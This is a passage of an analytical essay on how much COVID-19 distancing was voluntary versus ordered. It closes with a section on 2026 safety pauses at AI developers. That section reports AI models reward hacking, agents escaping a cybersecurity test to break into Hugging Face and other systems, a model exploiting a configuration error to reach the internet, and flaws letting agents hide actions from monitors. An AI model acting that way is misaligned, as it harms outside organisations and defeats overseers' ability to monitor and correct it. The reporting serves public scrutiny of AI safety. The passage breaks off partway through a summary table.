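Some of the decline before the state orders, which the Maryland team calls "spontaneous", followed other orders. The team's model covers only statewide stay-at-home orders, so it misses earlier local ones such as the Bay Area's. According to Cronin and Evans, 30% of the US population lived in counties that ordered residents to stay home before their states did. Most Americans were also under school closures and restaurant bans before any stay-at-home order applied to them.

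The orders may also have had little effect because they came late, when most people who could easily stay home were probably already doing so. After the orders, almost two-thirds of Americans still traveled more than a mile from home on a typical day, many of them to buy food or to work at jobs they could not do remotely. An order in early March would have reached more people who had not yet changed their behavior, so the small effect of the late orders does not show that an early one would have failed.

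### What a fall before an order can show

An order's legal force cannot explain why people stay home before it takes effect. The order may still influence them if they know it is coming. Ohio, for example, announced its school closures four days ahead, and some parents may have changed their plans at once. Residents of other states could also see California's order and expect one of their own.

An early drop in movement also does not show that each person chose to stay home. An office worker whose employer closed the building and a student whose university moved online both appear in the data as people who stayed home. Their behavior was voluntary in the sense that no official order required it, but their employer or university had made the decision for them. Cronin and Evans note that visits to offices probably depended more on employers than on customers.

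It is also hard to tell which news people were responding to, since the NBA's suspension was only one of several alarming announcements on 11 March. Lee and colleagues point to the national emergency declaration of 13 March, when the share of people staying home began to rise rapidly. But by then the share of phones home all day had already departed from its earlier pattern in every state, so the declaration may have reinforced the change but could not have started it.

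A fall in movement after an order is just as hard to interpret. Stay-at-home orders came on average three days before a county's first death, and the two could easily have affected behavior in the same week. The economists Goolsbee and Syverson compared neighboring places under different rules, which helps to separate the effect of an order from the effect of the news around it.

### Britain and the rest of Europe

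Britain moved from advice to closures to a lockdown within eight days, and travel fell by more at each stage. On Wednesday 18 March, two days after the government advised people to avoid non-essential contact and travel, Facebook users still made about 99% as many trips as in the baseline week. By Friday 20 March, the figure was about 87%. Schools, pubs, restaurants and gyms then closed, and on Monday 23 March trips were at about 67%. That evening the prime minister told people they must stay at home. The steepest fall came the next day, and by Thursday trips were down to about 37%.

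Of the 62-point fall between 18 and 26 March, about 12 points came before the closures, 20 with them and 30 after the lockdown announcement. Government played a much larger role here than in the American studies. The British baseline exaggerates the difference somewhat because it includes a weekend, when people travel less, so a weekday at 99% of the baseline was already below a normal weekday. Jeffrey and colleagues conclude that movement began to decline about a week before the lockdown.

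They also looked for break dates, and their best model placed the first on 13 March, the same week as the American breaks. That date deserves little weight because the Facebook data began on 10 March and each segment needed at least three weekdays, so the method could hardly have found an earlier break.

Most of the British response to the lockdown came before it became legally enforceable on 26 March. People seem to have responded to a clear instruction from the prime minister rather than to the risk of a fine. Compliance later weakened slightly, and trips began to increase again in early April while the lockdown was still in place.

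Across Europe, mandatory measures went with larger falls than non-mandatory ones. Woskie and colleagues found these differences in time spent away from home:

| Measure | Non-mandatory | Mandatory |
|---|---|---|
| Stay-at-home policy | 8.4% less | 16.7% less |
| Workplace closures | 11.2% less | 13.3% less |
| Limits on large gatherings | No significant change | 7.8% less |

The difference is clearest for stay-at-home policies, but even there the confidence intervals overlap (1.8% to 14.9% for non-mandatory policies and 9.7% to 23.7% for mandatory ones). Making workplace closures mandatory seems to have added little. Governments also adopted several measures within days of one another, mostly between 12 and 19 March, so the study cannot fully separate their effects. Countries that chose mandatory measures may have differed in other ways, such as public trust in government.

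Italy offers some evidence of voluntary distancing in Europe. Movement there began to fall in the week of 1 March, before the lockdown of the north on 8 March, though the government had already closed off several towns. Of the 27 countries, Sweden had the smallest decline, about 20%, and Spain the largest, nearly 70%. Spain ordered its population to stay home and Sweden never did, but Spain also had a much more severe early outbreak, so its people had more reason to stay home even without an order.

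## How much of the change was voluntary

In the week of 12 April 2020, Americans made about 60% fewer visits to businesses than at the start of March. The worsening outbreak frightened customers and pushed governors to act within the same few weeks, so the change in visits from before an order to after it reflects both the order and the fear.

Cronin and Evans compared counties across the country and attributed 2–25% of the change to stay-at-home orders. But counties in Washington State and Alabama, for example, differed in much more than their rules in March 2020. It is better to compare places that share jobs, shops and local news but have different governments.

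### Neighboring counties under different rules

Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, compared businesses in the same commuting zone that were under different stay-at-home rules. They used SafeGraph's weekly counts of visits to 2.25 million business locations in 110 industries. A commuting zone is a set of counties that form one local labor market, and some zones cross a state border. In the Quad Cities, for example, Moline and Rock Island in Illinois were under a stay-at-home order, while Davenport and Bettendorf in Iowa never were. Elsewhere the difference lasted only days, as when Illinois issued its order on 20 March and Wisconsin did so the following week.

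They measured changes in log points, which are hundredths of a natural logarithm. For small changes, a log point is almost the same as a percent, so a fall of 7 log points is a fall of about 7%. The difference is larger for big changes, and a fall of 70 log points is a fall in visits of about 50%, because e^−0.70 is about 0.50.

In simplified form, their full model is

ln(visits) = shop effect + b × order + d × deaths + zone-week effect + error,

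where "order" is 1 if the shop's county was under a stay-at-home order that week and 0 if it was not. The number b is then the estimated effect of the order.

The shop effect and the zone-week effect are fixed effects, constants that the model estimates separately for each shop and for each commuting zone in each week. The shop constant removes a shop's usual level of trade, so the model compares a supermarket with itself in other weeks and not with the kiosk next door. The zone-week constant removes anything that affected all the shops in a zone equally that week, such as a frightening headline or a snowstorm. That leaves only the differences between shops in the same zone and week, some under an order and some not.

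Goolsbee and Syverson added these adjustments in steps, and the estimated effect of a county's order shrank:

| What the model adjusts for | Effect of the order, in log points | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Each shop's usual level | −71 | −51% |
| The same, plus any statewide order | −60 | −45% |
| The same, plus deaths in the county | −55 | −42% |
| Shop's usual level, county deaths, and everything shared across the commuting zone that week | −8 | −7% |

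The last row implies that most of the lost visits to shops would have been lost even without stay-at-home orders, though the first row, taken alone, suggests that the orders cut visits by half. Suppose a café in Moline fell from 100 visits to 50 while a similar café in Davenport, across the river, fell from 100 to 54. A before-and-after comparison would attribute all 50 lost visits in Moline to the Illinois order. Using the Davenport café as the baseline, the order's effect is only the difference between 54 and 50, or about 7%.

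The estimate is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 9%. It is nearly the same in zones that bordered a place with no order (7%) and in zones where the timing of orders differed (8%). Customers do not seem to have rushed to the shops the week before an order, or to have driven farther to shop once it began. Either behavior would have exaggerated the orders' effect.

### Deaths, busy shops and repealed orders

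Fear of infection is the obvious alternative to orders as an explanation, and Goolsbee and Syverson found several signs of it. Visits fell further in counties with more COVID-19 deaths, even within the same commuting zone. Applied to the whole country, this relationship would account for a fall of about 30%, or half the total. That extrapolation is rough because people also react to deaths far from home, which a comparison of neighboring counties cannot measure.

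Customers also avoided crowded places. Within each industry and state, visits to the busiest fifth of businesses fell by more than 70% by mid-April, while visits to the quietest fifth fell by only about 45%. This pattern did not appear in the same weeks of 2019. The shift was stronger where more people had died of COVID-19, which suggests that fear contributed, although stay-at-home orders also moved customers away from the busiest businesses.

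Some governments lifted their orders before the data end on 16 May. If the orders had been holding customers back, visits should have risen sharply. They rose by about 5%, compared with a fall of about 8% when the orders began. The difference in size between the two changes is not statistically significant.

*Mandated and Voluntary Social Distancing during the COVID-19 Epidemic* (Gupta, Simon and Wing, 2020) found that movement increased rapidly as states reopened, but most of the increase came before the official reopening dates, and reopening policies explained almost none of it. Most of the other early studies it reviewed found that stay-at-home orders reduced movement by 5–10% in the first week, though there were a few outliers.

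### What "7 of 60 points" leaves out

Goolsbee and Syverson report that visits fell by 60 percentage points and that legal restrictions explain only 7 of them. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 7% is a share of the visits a shop would have had without the order. An order alone would have reduced a normal shop's visits from 100 to 93. But by mid-April everything else had already reduced those 100 visits to about 44, and 7% of 44 is only 3. On the log scale, where effects add up, the order accounts for about 8 of 90 log points. The order's share of the decline is therefore between 5% and 12%, depending on the calculation, which is small enough that the conclusion does not change much.

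A bigger problem is that the rest of the decline, like Cronin and Evans's private share, includes responses to government. The zone-week constant removes everything that neighboring counties shared, which for counties in the same state includes any statewide school closures, restaurant bans and emergency declaration. If a restaurant ban had emptied the main street of every town in a zone, the model would correctly attribute none of that decline to a stay-at-home order issued a week later, but it would be wrong to call the decline voluntary.

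"Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion" also found that more specific orders had large effects. Compared with other businesses in the same place and week, restaurants and bars lost about 25% of their visits under restaurant restrictions, while grocers and other food shops gained about 32%. Orders restricting nonessential businesses cut visits to those businesses by about a third. When the model includes these orders, the estimated effect of the general stay-at-home order falls to about 5%. The specific orders hardly changed total visits because customers went to permitted businesses instead. An evening in a bar probably carries more risk of infection than a trip for groceries, so the change in total visits understates how much these orders slowed the disease.

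An order in one state can also reduce visits to businesses in the other. If an Illinois employer closes because of the Illinois order, its employees from Iowa stop buying petrol and coffee in Iowa on the way to work. Visits then fall on both sides of the border, so the difference between them understates the order's effect. This could matter because commuting zones are defined by people living in one town and working in another.

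Goolsbee and Syverson attribute the great majority of the decline to consumers' own choices, but foot traffic also falls when owners close their businesses. Visits to sports teams' venues, for example, fell by about 92% between January and mid-April because the leagues had stopped playing, a private decision made by the leagues rather than by fans.

Goolsbee and Syverson left out factories and most other workplaces that customers do not visit. Fear among customers could not empty these workplaces, so the orders may have mattered more there. Tesla, for example, kept making cars at Fremont until the county's order forced it to stop.

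### Emergency declarations and hours at home

*Tracking Public and Private Responses to the COVID-19 Epidemic* (Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) found a much larger effect of government. It attributed about 55% of the increase in the time Americans spent at home to state emergency declarations. It also found that early, informative government actions affected movement more than stay-at-home orders did.

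An event study lines up the states by the number of days before or after each one acted, then measures how far each state departed from the national trend on each of those days. By this method, a declaration raised time at home by 22% after 20 days.

Next, they calculated what would have happened without any declarations by subtracting the estimated effect from each state's figures. Average time at home was 9.1 hours a day in the week to 3 March and 13.9 hours in the week to 14 April. Without the declarations it would have reached only 11.3 hours. The actual increase was 4.8 hours (13.9 − 9.1), and the increase without declarations would have been 2.2 hours (11.3 − 9.1). So

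2.2 / 4.8 ≈ 45%

of the increase would have happened anyway, and the declarations account for the other 2.6 hours, or 55%. The rounded hours give 46% and 54%, but the difference is trivial.

Gupta and colleagues describe even this response as mainly voluntary, because a state government that issued a declaration only told people that it took the danger seriously and left them to decide what to do. But the government still caused the change, so behavior could be voluntary without being independent of government. Estimates of voluntary distancing are therefore little help in judging what people would have done if officials had kept quiet.

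The 55% estimate may overstate the effect of emergency declarations. School closures and restaurant bans usually followed a declaration within days. The estimated effect was small at first and grew for three weeks, as it would if these later measures caused part of it, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. When they controlled for the other policies, the effect after 20 days was still 21%, which counts against this explanation but does not rule it out. Every state had declared an emergency by 16 March, so from then on they were comparing states that had declared earlier with states that had declared later. The states that declared earlier also tended to have earlier outbreaks.

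Neither Lasry and colleagues nor Cronin and Evans found such a lasting effect. It is more certain that information changed behavior than exactly what share of the change was voluntary. Announcing a county's first case reduced mixing, measured by how many other phones were at the places each phone visited, by about 46% after 20 days. County stay-at-home orders had no detectable effect on mixing.

### Whether orders replace caution or add to it

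The effects of orders and of fear may not be separate enough to add together, because an order might replace precautions that people would have taken anyway. If a cautious family would have stayed home once its county had 50 cases, even without an order, adding the two effects could count its staying home twice.

Records of time at home in about 3,100 American counties fit this idea. Time at home increased as local cases rose, and roughly 45 reported cases were associated with as much extra time at home as a stay-at-home order was. But once an order was in force, people responded less than half as strongly to further cases. If orders displaced voluntary caution, a county that relied on its residents' caution would have lost less by not issuing an order than the order's measured effect suggests. The response may also have weakened because people under an order were already home for most of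 the day and had less room to increase their time there.

Besley and Dray (2022), in *Pandemic responsiveness*, found the opposite relationship in data from about 20 million smartphones. People responded more strongly to local cases and deaths where restrictions were in place, though they also responded without them. A 1% increase in new cases in a county was associated with a 3% increase in the intensity of distancing, and a 1% increase in deaths with an 11% increase. The results may differ because the studies measured distancing differently. Both sets of results show that people responded to local danger without an order, but they differ on how much an order added.

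### Denmark and Sweden

Comparing Denmark with Sweden avoids a problem with comparing neighboring American counties, which shared school closures and restaurant bans. The two countries had similar outbreaks until early March 2020. Cases took off in both in the last week of February, and internet searches for symptoms rose similarly. On 11 March Denmark's prime minister announced a national lockdown that closed schools, universities and much of the public sector. A week later the government shut shopping malls, hairdressers and nightclubs, limited restaurants to takeaway, and banned gatherings of more than ten people. Sweden left most businesses open and relied mainly on advice.

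Sheridan, Andersen and colleagues (2020) compared consumer spending in Sweden and Denmark using records from Danske Bank, a large Scandinavian bank. An earlier version, *Pandemic, Shutdown and Consumer Spending* (Andersen, Hansen and colleagues, 2020), describes the data, which cover card payments, cash withdrawals, mobile payments and online bills of about 860,000 customers up to 5 April. Sheridan, Andersen and colleagues estimated that spending fell by about 25% in Sweden and by a further 4 percentage points in Denmark (95% confidence interval 3 to 5). Roughly 4 of Denmark's 29 points, or 14%, were therefore due to its stricter rules. That share is close to the estimates for the United States, even though Denmark's rules included many of the closures that the American comparison leaves out.

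Comparing Denmark and Sweden supports the view that most of the economic damage would have happened without a lockdown, but it is less useful for measuring how much people reduced their contact. Sweden had legal restrictions too. It banned gatherings of more than 500 people on 11 March and more than 50 on 27 March, and from 24 March bars and restaurants could serve customers only at tables. It also advised employers to let staff work from home and people over 70 to limit close contact. The 4-point difference is therefore the effect of Denmark's stricter policy compared with Sweden's lighter one, and part of Sweden's 25% drop was a response to its own government. Andersen and colleagues note that some Swedish and Danish merchants may have closed by choice to protect their workers.

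Spending is also a poor measure of contact, because people who shop online spend money without meeting anyone. Swedes cut their spending almost as much as Danes did, but time away from home fell less in Sweden than in any other country Woskie and colleagues studied.

Deaths in Sweden and Denmark began to diverge about two weeks after Denmark's lockdown. Weekly deaths rose to more than 40% above normal in Sweden but leveled off at around 5% above normal in Denmark. By August, Denmark had had 200 excess deaths and Sweden 5,500, according to ProMarket's *Social Distancing Laws Cause Only Small Losses of Economic Activity* (2020), the economists' own summary of their research. Sweden has less than twice Denmark's population, so its excess deaths per person were still about fifteen times Denmark's. Lockdown is only one possible reason for the difference. *Social Distancing Policies in the Coronavirus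 Battle* compares the two governments' measures in detail and concludes that it is difficult to determine how effective Danish laws were relative to Swedish recommendations.

The lockdown reduced total spending among people aged 18 to 29 but increased it among people over 70. Andersen and colleagues suggest that the young, who had less to fear from the disease, cut back further only because the law closed the places they went to. This reduced infections, and older people then felt safer on buses and in shops.

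### Does voluntary distancing come too late?

The Danish results on age fit a common objection to relying on voluntary distancing, which is that people protect themselves but give too little weight to those they might infect. Gupta and colleagues argued in April 2020 that, for this reason, private responses alone were unlikely to contain the epidemic. So people can accept that most distancing was voluntary and still think governments should have ordered more of it, and sooner.

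People who weigh only their own risk will also tend to act late, because that risk is low until many others are infected. Andersson found in *Voluntary or mandatory restrictions?* that voluntary distancing in Europe in 2020 was greater where infection rates were already high. When a disease spreads exponentially, waiting for visible danger allows many more infections. Suppose infections double every three and a half days and the first deaths come three weeks after the infections that caused them. By the time those deaths frighten people into staying home, infections have doubled six times and 64 times as many people have been infected.

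The objection fits New York better than it fits much of the rest of the United States. Americans in every state began to stay home in the same week, ahead of government stay-at-home orders. That was early in the outbreak in a state like Nebraska but late in the worst-hit places. In New York City, the virus had already been spreading widely for weeks.

*Economic and Epidemiological Effects of Mandated and Spontaneous Social Distancing* (Bodenstein, Corsetti and Guerrieri, 2021) tries to measure whether voluntary distancing was less effective than mandated distancing at lowering the reproduction rate, the average number of people each infected person infects. It uses Google's index of residential mobility to measure how much people stayed home. The paper attributes most of the fall in movement to spontaneous distancing. But it finds that a 1% increase in staying home cut the reproduction rate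 by 3.5% when the increase was caused by a stay-at-home order, and by only 2.3% when it was spontaneous.

The orders themselves achieved little by this estimate. They raised the residential index by 1.85%, which implies a reduction in the reproduction rate of

1.85 × 3.5 ≈ 6.5%,

enough to bring it from 2 down to about 1.9. An epidemic keeps growing until the rate falls below 1.

Spontaneous distancing affected jobs nearly as much as distancing under orders. For each 1% increase in staying home, the effect on new claims for unemployment benefits was 0.15 if it was spontaneous and 0.17 if an order caused it. Since spontaneous distancing slowed the disease less, achieving the same reduction in infections through private decisions meant about a third more job losses. That ratio is rough because it uses the central estimates and ignores their uncertainty. The orders might have raised unemployment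 by about two percentage points, by the study's estimate, compared with a total rise of about ten points between March and April.

The main weakness of this comparison is its measure of spontaneous distancing. Bodenstein and colleagues treated the two weeks to 17 March as free of mandatory measures because no state had yet issued a stay-at-home order, but by then many Americans were already under school closures and bans on large gatherings. The researchers also used each state's vote in the 2016 presidential election to isolate changes in movement that did not result from the outbreak, but states that voted differently also differed in density, travel and much else that affects how fast a virus spreads.

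Simulations do not clearly favor orders either. *The unequal effects of the health–economy trade-off during the COVID-19 pandemic*, published in 2023, models an epidemic and varies people's fear and business closures separately. Closing all nonessential businesses raised unemployment by 64% and cut deaths by 35% compared with leaving everything open. Raising fear above its actual level, while keeping the actual closures, raised unemployment by 40% and cut deaths by 50%. These results show that a sufficiently frightened public can prevent many deaths at a high economic cost, with or without an order. They do not establish that fear works better than closures, because the two scenarios start from different situations.

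Andersson found that additional restrictions reduced excess deaths only slightly while their economic cost rose quickly, and he did not conclude that Europe needed more orders. Someone could consistently believe both that voluntary distancing tends to come late and that many later restrictions were not worth their cost.

### Evidence for a larger role of orders

Most early American studies found that stay-at-home orders had a small effect, and *Japan's voluntary lockdown*, a 2021 study, interprets them the same way. Goolsbee and Syverson also cite research on South Korea, where employment fell in regions with large outbreaks even though the government had not imposed large lockdowns. But they mention two American studies that found orders had a much larger effect. One attributed 60% of the fall in employment to state policies, though it could not rule out that the fall had started earlier.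 The other found that lockdowns had a large effect on spending, but it relied on people's own reports of whether they were under one.

International comparisons are also less one-sided. König and Winkler (2021), in *COVID-19*, studied economic growth in 42 countries during the first three quarters of 2020. The death rate, which they used as a sign of voluntary distancing, was important in some of their methods. But in panel regressions, which follow the same countries over several quarters, the strictness of the lockdown mattered more. Stricter measures were associated with lower growth in the same quarter and a partial rebound in the next. Gross domestic product includes the output of factories and building sites, where an order can stop work that would continue even if customers were afraid, so this result need not contradict the American findings about shops.

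In a 2025 reassessment, Yang and colleagues concluded that lockdowns and voluntary distancing both mattered. They modeled movement separately for each American state, using confirmed cases, deaths and whether the state was under a lockdown. Together, these explained about 71% of the day-to-day variation in movement in a typical state. Without the lockdown variable, the figure fell to 46%.

That conclusion may overstate the effect of lockdowns for the same reason as the first row of Goolsbee and Syverson's results. A model of a single state over time doesn't compare it with a neighboring place, so the estimated effect of the lockdown also includes the effect of any national fear that peaked while the lockdown was in force. Yang and colleagues do note that much of the fall in movement came before the statewide lockdowns.

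Their more original argument is that the voluntary response differed between states because people respond to reported cases and deaths only as far as they believe the reports. In their model, giving every state the weak response of West Virginia would have led to more than 240,000 additional deaths before June 2020, while giving every state the strong response of Massachusetts would have saved only 24,000 lives.

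Whether a lockdown could save lives with less economic loss than voluntary distancing also varied greatly by state, which a single national figure for the value of orders doesn't show. In some states, a lockdown could have saved as many lives as voluntary distancing did while allowing 75% more movement. In others, it would have meant almost 20% less economic activity.

Yang and colleagues inferred how credible people found the official reports by looking at how strongly movement responded to them. The response was weaker where President Trump was more popular and stronger where more people were highly educated. A weak response might reflect distrust of the figures, but it might also mean that more people had jobs they could not do from home.

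## AI developers that paused work in 2026

In 2026 several developers of the most capable AI models stopped or delayed parts of their work because of safety concerns. No government is known to have ordered any of these pauses, so there is no official order from which to measure a lead time. One can still ask what prompted each pause, how much work stopped, and whether the company had already caused harm.

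### Early pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI

Many of the year's pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks such as programming problems. Each attempt receives a score, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. RL usually follows pre-training, in which the model learns from a large amount of text. During RL a model often runs code and uses other software, so it can affect real computers before anyone has decided it is safe to release.

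*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the year's first pauses at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In February the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on a model called Mythos Preview. The model had begun reward hacking, or finding ways to score well without doing the assigned task. Anthropic went back to a version saved before the behavior appeared, changed the tasks and continued training.

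In April Anthropic froze all changes to its RL environments, the sets of tasks and scoring rules used in training, for about a month. Staff had been producing new environments faster than the company could check them. During the freeze it found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using and removed those environments until they were fixed. Anthropic does not say that training itself stopped.

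In spring 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing most new features. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents this as a new step in September, but Anthropic says most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer.

These are good examples of acting before any known harm to outsiders. However, Anthropic published them only on 31 August, a month after admitting that Claude had broken into other organizations' systems. The company also concedes that the spring work was incomplete. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about an environment as false alarms, and Anthropic suspects that such gaps contributed to the break-ins.

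To find out what the discarded environments could have done, Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed ones. In simulations, the model attacked other systems and tried to get around safety monitoring in order to cheat. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. The April freeze therefore probably addressed a real danger, although Anthropic designed and ran the test itself.

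OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, paused internal use of an unreleased model built to work alone for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, says that the model got around restrictions meant to contain it and took unauthorized actions. OpenAI does not say how long the pause lasted, only that limited access had resumed several weeks before the post.

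During the pause, OpenAI trained the model to retain its instructions better over long sessions. It also built a monitor that reviews whole tasks, because a series of individually acceptable steps can add up to something forbidden. When staff replayed some of the earlier situations, the monitor caught considerably more of the unwanted behavior than before, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity. OpenAI had given only a few people access and was watching what the model did, so it could stop before anyone outside was seriously affected.

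### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

On the day OpenAI published that account, it also found that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents are AI models that carry out long tasks using tools such as web browsers and code. Earlier in July, a large group of them had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. They had also reached four other services, which OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

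OpenAI first stopped running its most capable models on research computers where the models could run code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way of running code "fairly quickly", then reviewed the stopped work case by case. It also shut down the research model mainly responsible, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access, as OpenAI (2026) reported in an update on 28 July.

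OpenAI disclosed the training pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August. It had halted RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The two weeks had ended by then, but its largest planned RL run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that this run restarted on 28 August and that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold as of 1 September.

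Fortune reported that OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations, other research, and work on products for customers. OpenAI said the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not quantify either. It estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

OpenAI paused partly because of the attack and partly because of what Astra, a model it was preparing, might do. On 7 August it concluded that Astra might reach "Critical", the highest level of cybersecurity risk in its own safety policy. But OpenAI describes the two-week training halt as following the attack, and it is hard to tell whether the test results alone would have led to one.

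### Anthropic's halt in August

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It reviewed 141,000 past evaluation runs and reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests.

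Anthropic paused outside organizations' cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. For several weeks, it also stopped using higher-risk reinforcement learning (RL) environments with unreleased models. By 31 August, the evaluations had resumed under new rules. Most RL had also resumed, but some high-risk environments were still on hold pending manual review or better monitoring.

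Anthropic halted both cybersecurity evaluations and RL in some environments. Companies run cybersecurity evaluations to find out how dangerous a model is, so halting them reduces the chance of another accident but does not make the next model less capable. It can also leave the company knowing less about the model. Halting RL slows a model's progress, but Anthropic did not say how much of its RL took place in the environments it stopped, so the size of the slowdown is unknown.

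### OpenAI's September pause and two held-back models

OpenAI stopped training again on 20 September, about three weeks after restarting its largest run. One of its research models had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI said it had contained the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

*OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*, a Russian-language report by The Insider, describes the pause as OpenAI's second in three months. It adds that, shortly before, the public had learned that OpenAI agents collecting data from US government websites had gone beyond their assigned tasks.

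On 1 October OpenAI restarted both RL and "internal inference" for its most capable models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Inference means running a trained model, so OpenAI had also restricted its own researchers' use of its best models. The pause therefore seems to have been broader than the one in August, though three days shorter. It apparently did not affect customer products.

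OpenAI waited until 23 October to announce that training had restarted. During the pause, it had teams of its own agents try to escape from its training environments. They escaped in several ways, which the company says it then blocked. OpenAI said the tests had revealed no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors detecting it, but this does not rule out a difficult way.

A day before the announcement, two independent AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, reported flaws they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

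The 11-day pause in September led OpenAI to change how it trains its most capable models. It now trains them without internet access, using a stored copy of web material instead of live websites, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI will keep the restriction until its safeguards improve enough to "justify broader internet access", but has not said what would be enough. The restriction may well matter more than the pause did, because it applies to every later training run.

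On 28 September, during the pause, news came that OpenAI had also shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Its researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it had to weigh the model's capability against unauthorized behavior, KTVU reported. The model is not known to have harmed anyone outside the company. OpenAI already had a new flagship on the market, GPT-6 Astra, so it lost less by holding back an update than it would have by holding back the flagship.

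In mid-September Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had also delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, though he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. In August Meta had disclosed that Muse had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. This incident may have led to the delay, but the connection is unconfirmed. It is also unclear how long the delay lasted and what work continued.

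### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait at least six weeks before training its next model. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) paraphrased him as saying the delay "was not due to a specific security incident or concern". Amodei said Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard of safety.

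Anthropic delayed the start of pre-training from November to January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) gives January as the earliest date, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by then. Meanwhile, Anthropic moved technical staff to safety and security and set up new computing systems to protect its models from theft. It also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei said he still considered a complete halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

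Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to help develop later ones. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days, and attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors.

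Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising $81 billion, and within days they were trading below the offering price. Amodei described the delays in releasing models as costly, but gave no figure. Announcing a delay to new shareholders at that point suggests that Anthropic was willing to bear some cost for safety, though a six-week delay with existing products still on sale is limited evidence of how much.

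### Missed signs and late disclosures

The same companies were slow to notice some problems and to disclose others. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal OpenAI service. Within days, the company repaired the service and restarted its cybersecurity evaluations, before the managers handling the outage understood what the agents had been doing. Those evaluations led to the attack on Hugging Face.

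Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs, and OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of them. About seven weeks passed between the first sighting in late May and the general halt in July. OpenAI was already monitoring most of its staff's use of coding agents and many of its training runs, but not these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

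Hugging Face detected the attack itself and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that OpenAI identified itself five days later. OpenAI had been slow to understand what its agents were doing and connected them to the attack only on 20 July, but it went public the next day.

Other disclosures took much longer. Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test in May, but Google confirmed this only on 18 September, after an inquiry by The Wall Street Journal, according to KTVU. The delay was at least three and a half months, and Google is not known to have paused any work in response. The Australian government learned of a June breach involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, only on 10 September, at least ten weeks later.

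Late disclosure matters because companies can learn from each other's accidents. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own systems, and within nine days it had found three break-ins of its own. If Google had disclosed its May incident promptly, OpenAI and Anthropic might have checked their test environments before July. By October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents, so only some of the incidents made headlines.

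The release of GPT-6 Astra looks hasty. On 1 September, OpenAI rated the model Critical, its first to receive that rating. The rating means that Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. On 3 September, OpenAI began offering it to a limited set of organizations, with all paying ChatGPT users to follow "over the coming days" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

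The two-day figure is misleading, because OpenAI had suspected since 7 August that Astra might be Critical and so had 27 days to prepare. In that time it delayed parts of the model's development, added monitoring, and decided to restrict the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden cybersecurity help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Further safeguards were meant to catch requests that Astra failed to refuse.

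The stronger criticism is that OpenAI judged its own work. It set the threshold, ran the tests, decided that the remaining risk was acceptable and then sold the product. *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, calls the product "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". OpenAI launched it two days after the rating, so outsiders had almost no time to question the decision.

### Warnings and harm already done

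The pauses fall into rough groups according to what had happened first.

| Pause or delay (2026) | What set it off | Length | Had the company's AI already harmed outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic discards recent training, February | Reward hacking in one model | Three days of training lost | None known at the time |
| Anthropic freezes changes to RL environments, April | Flaws in training tasks | About a month | None known at the time |
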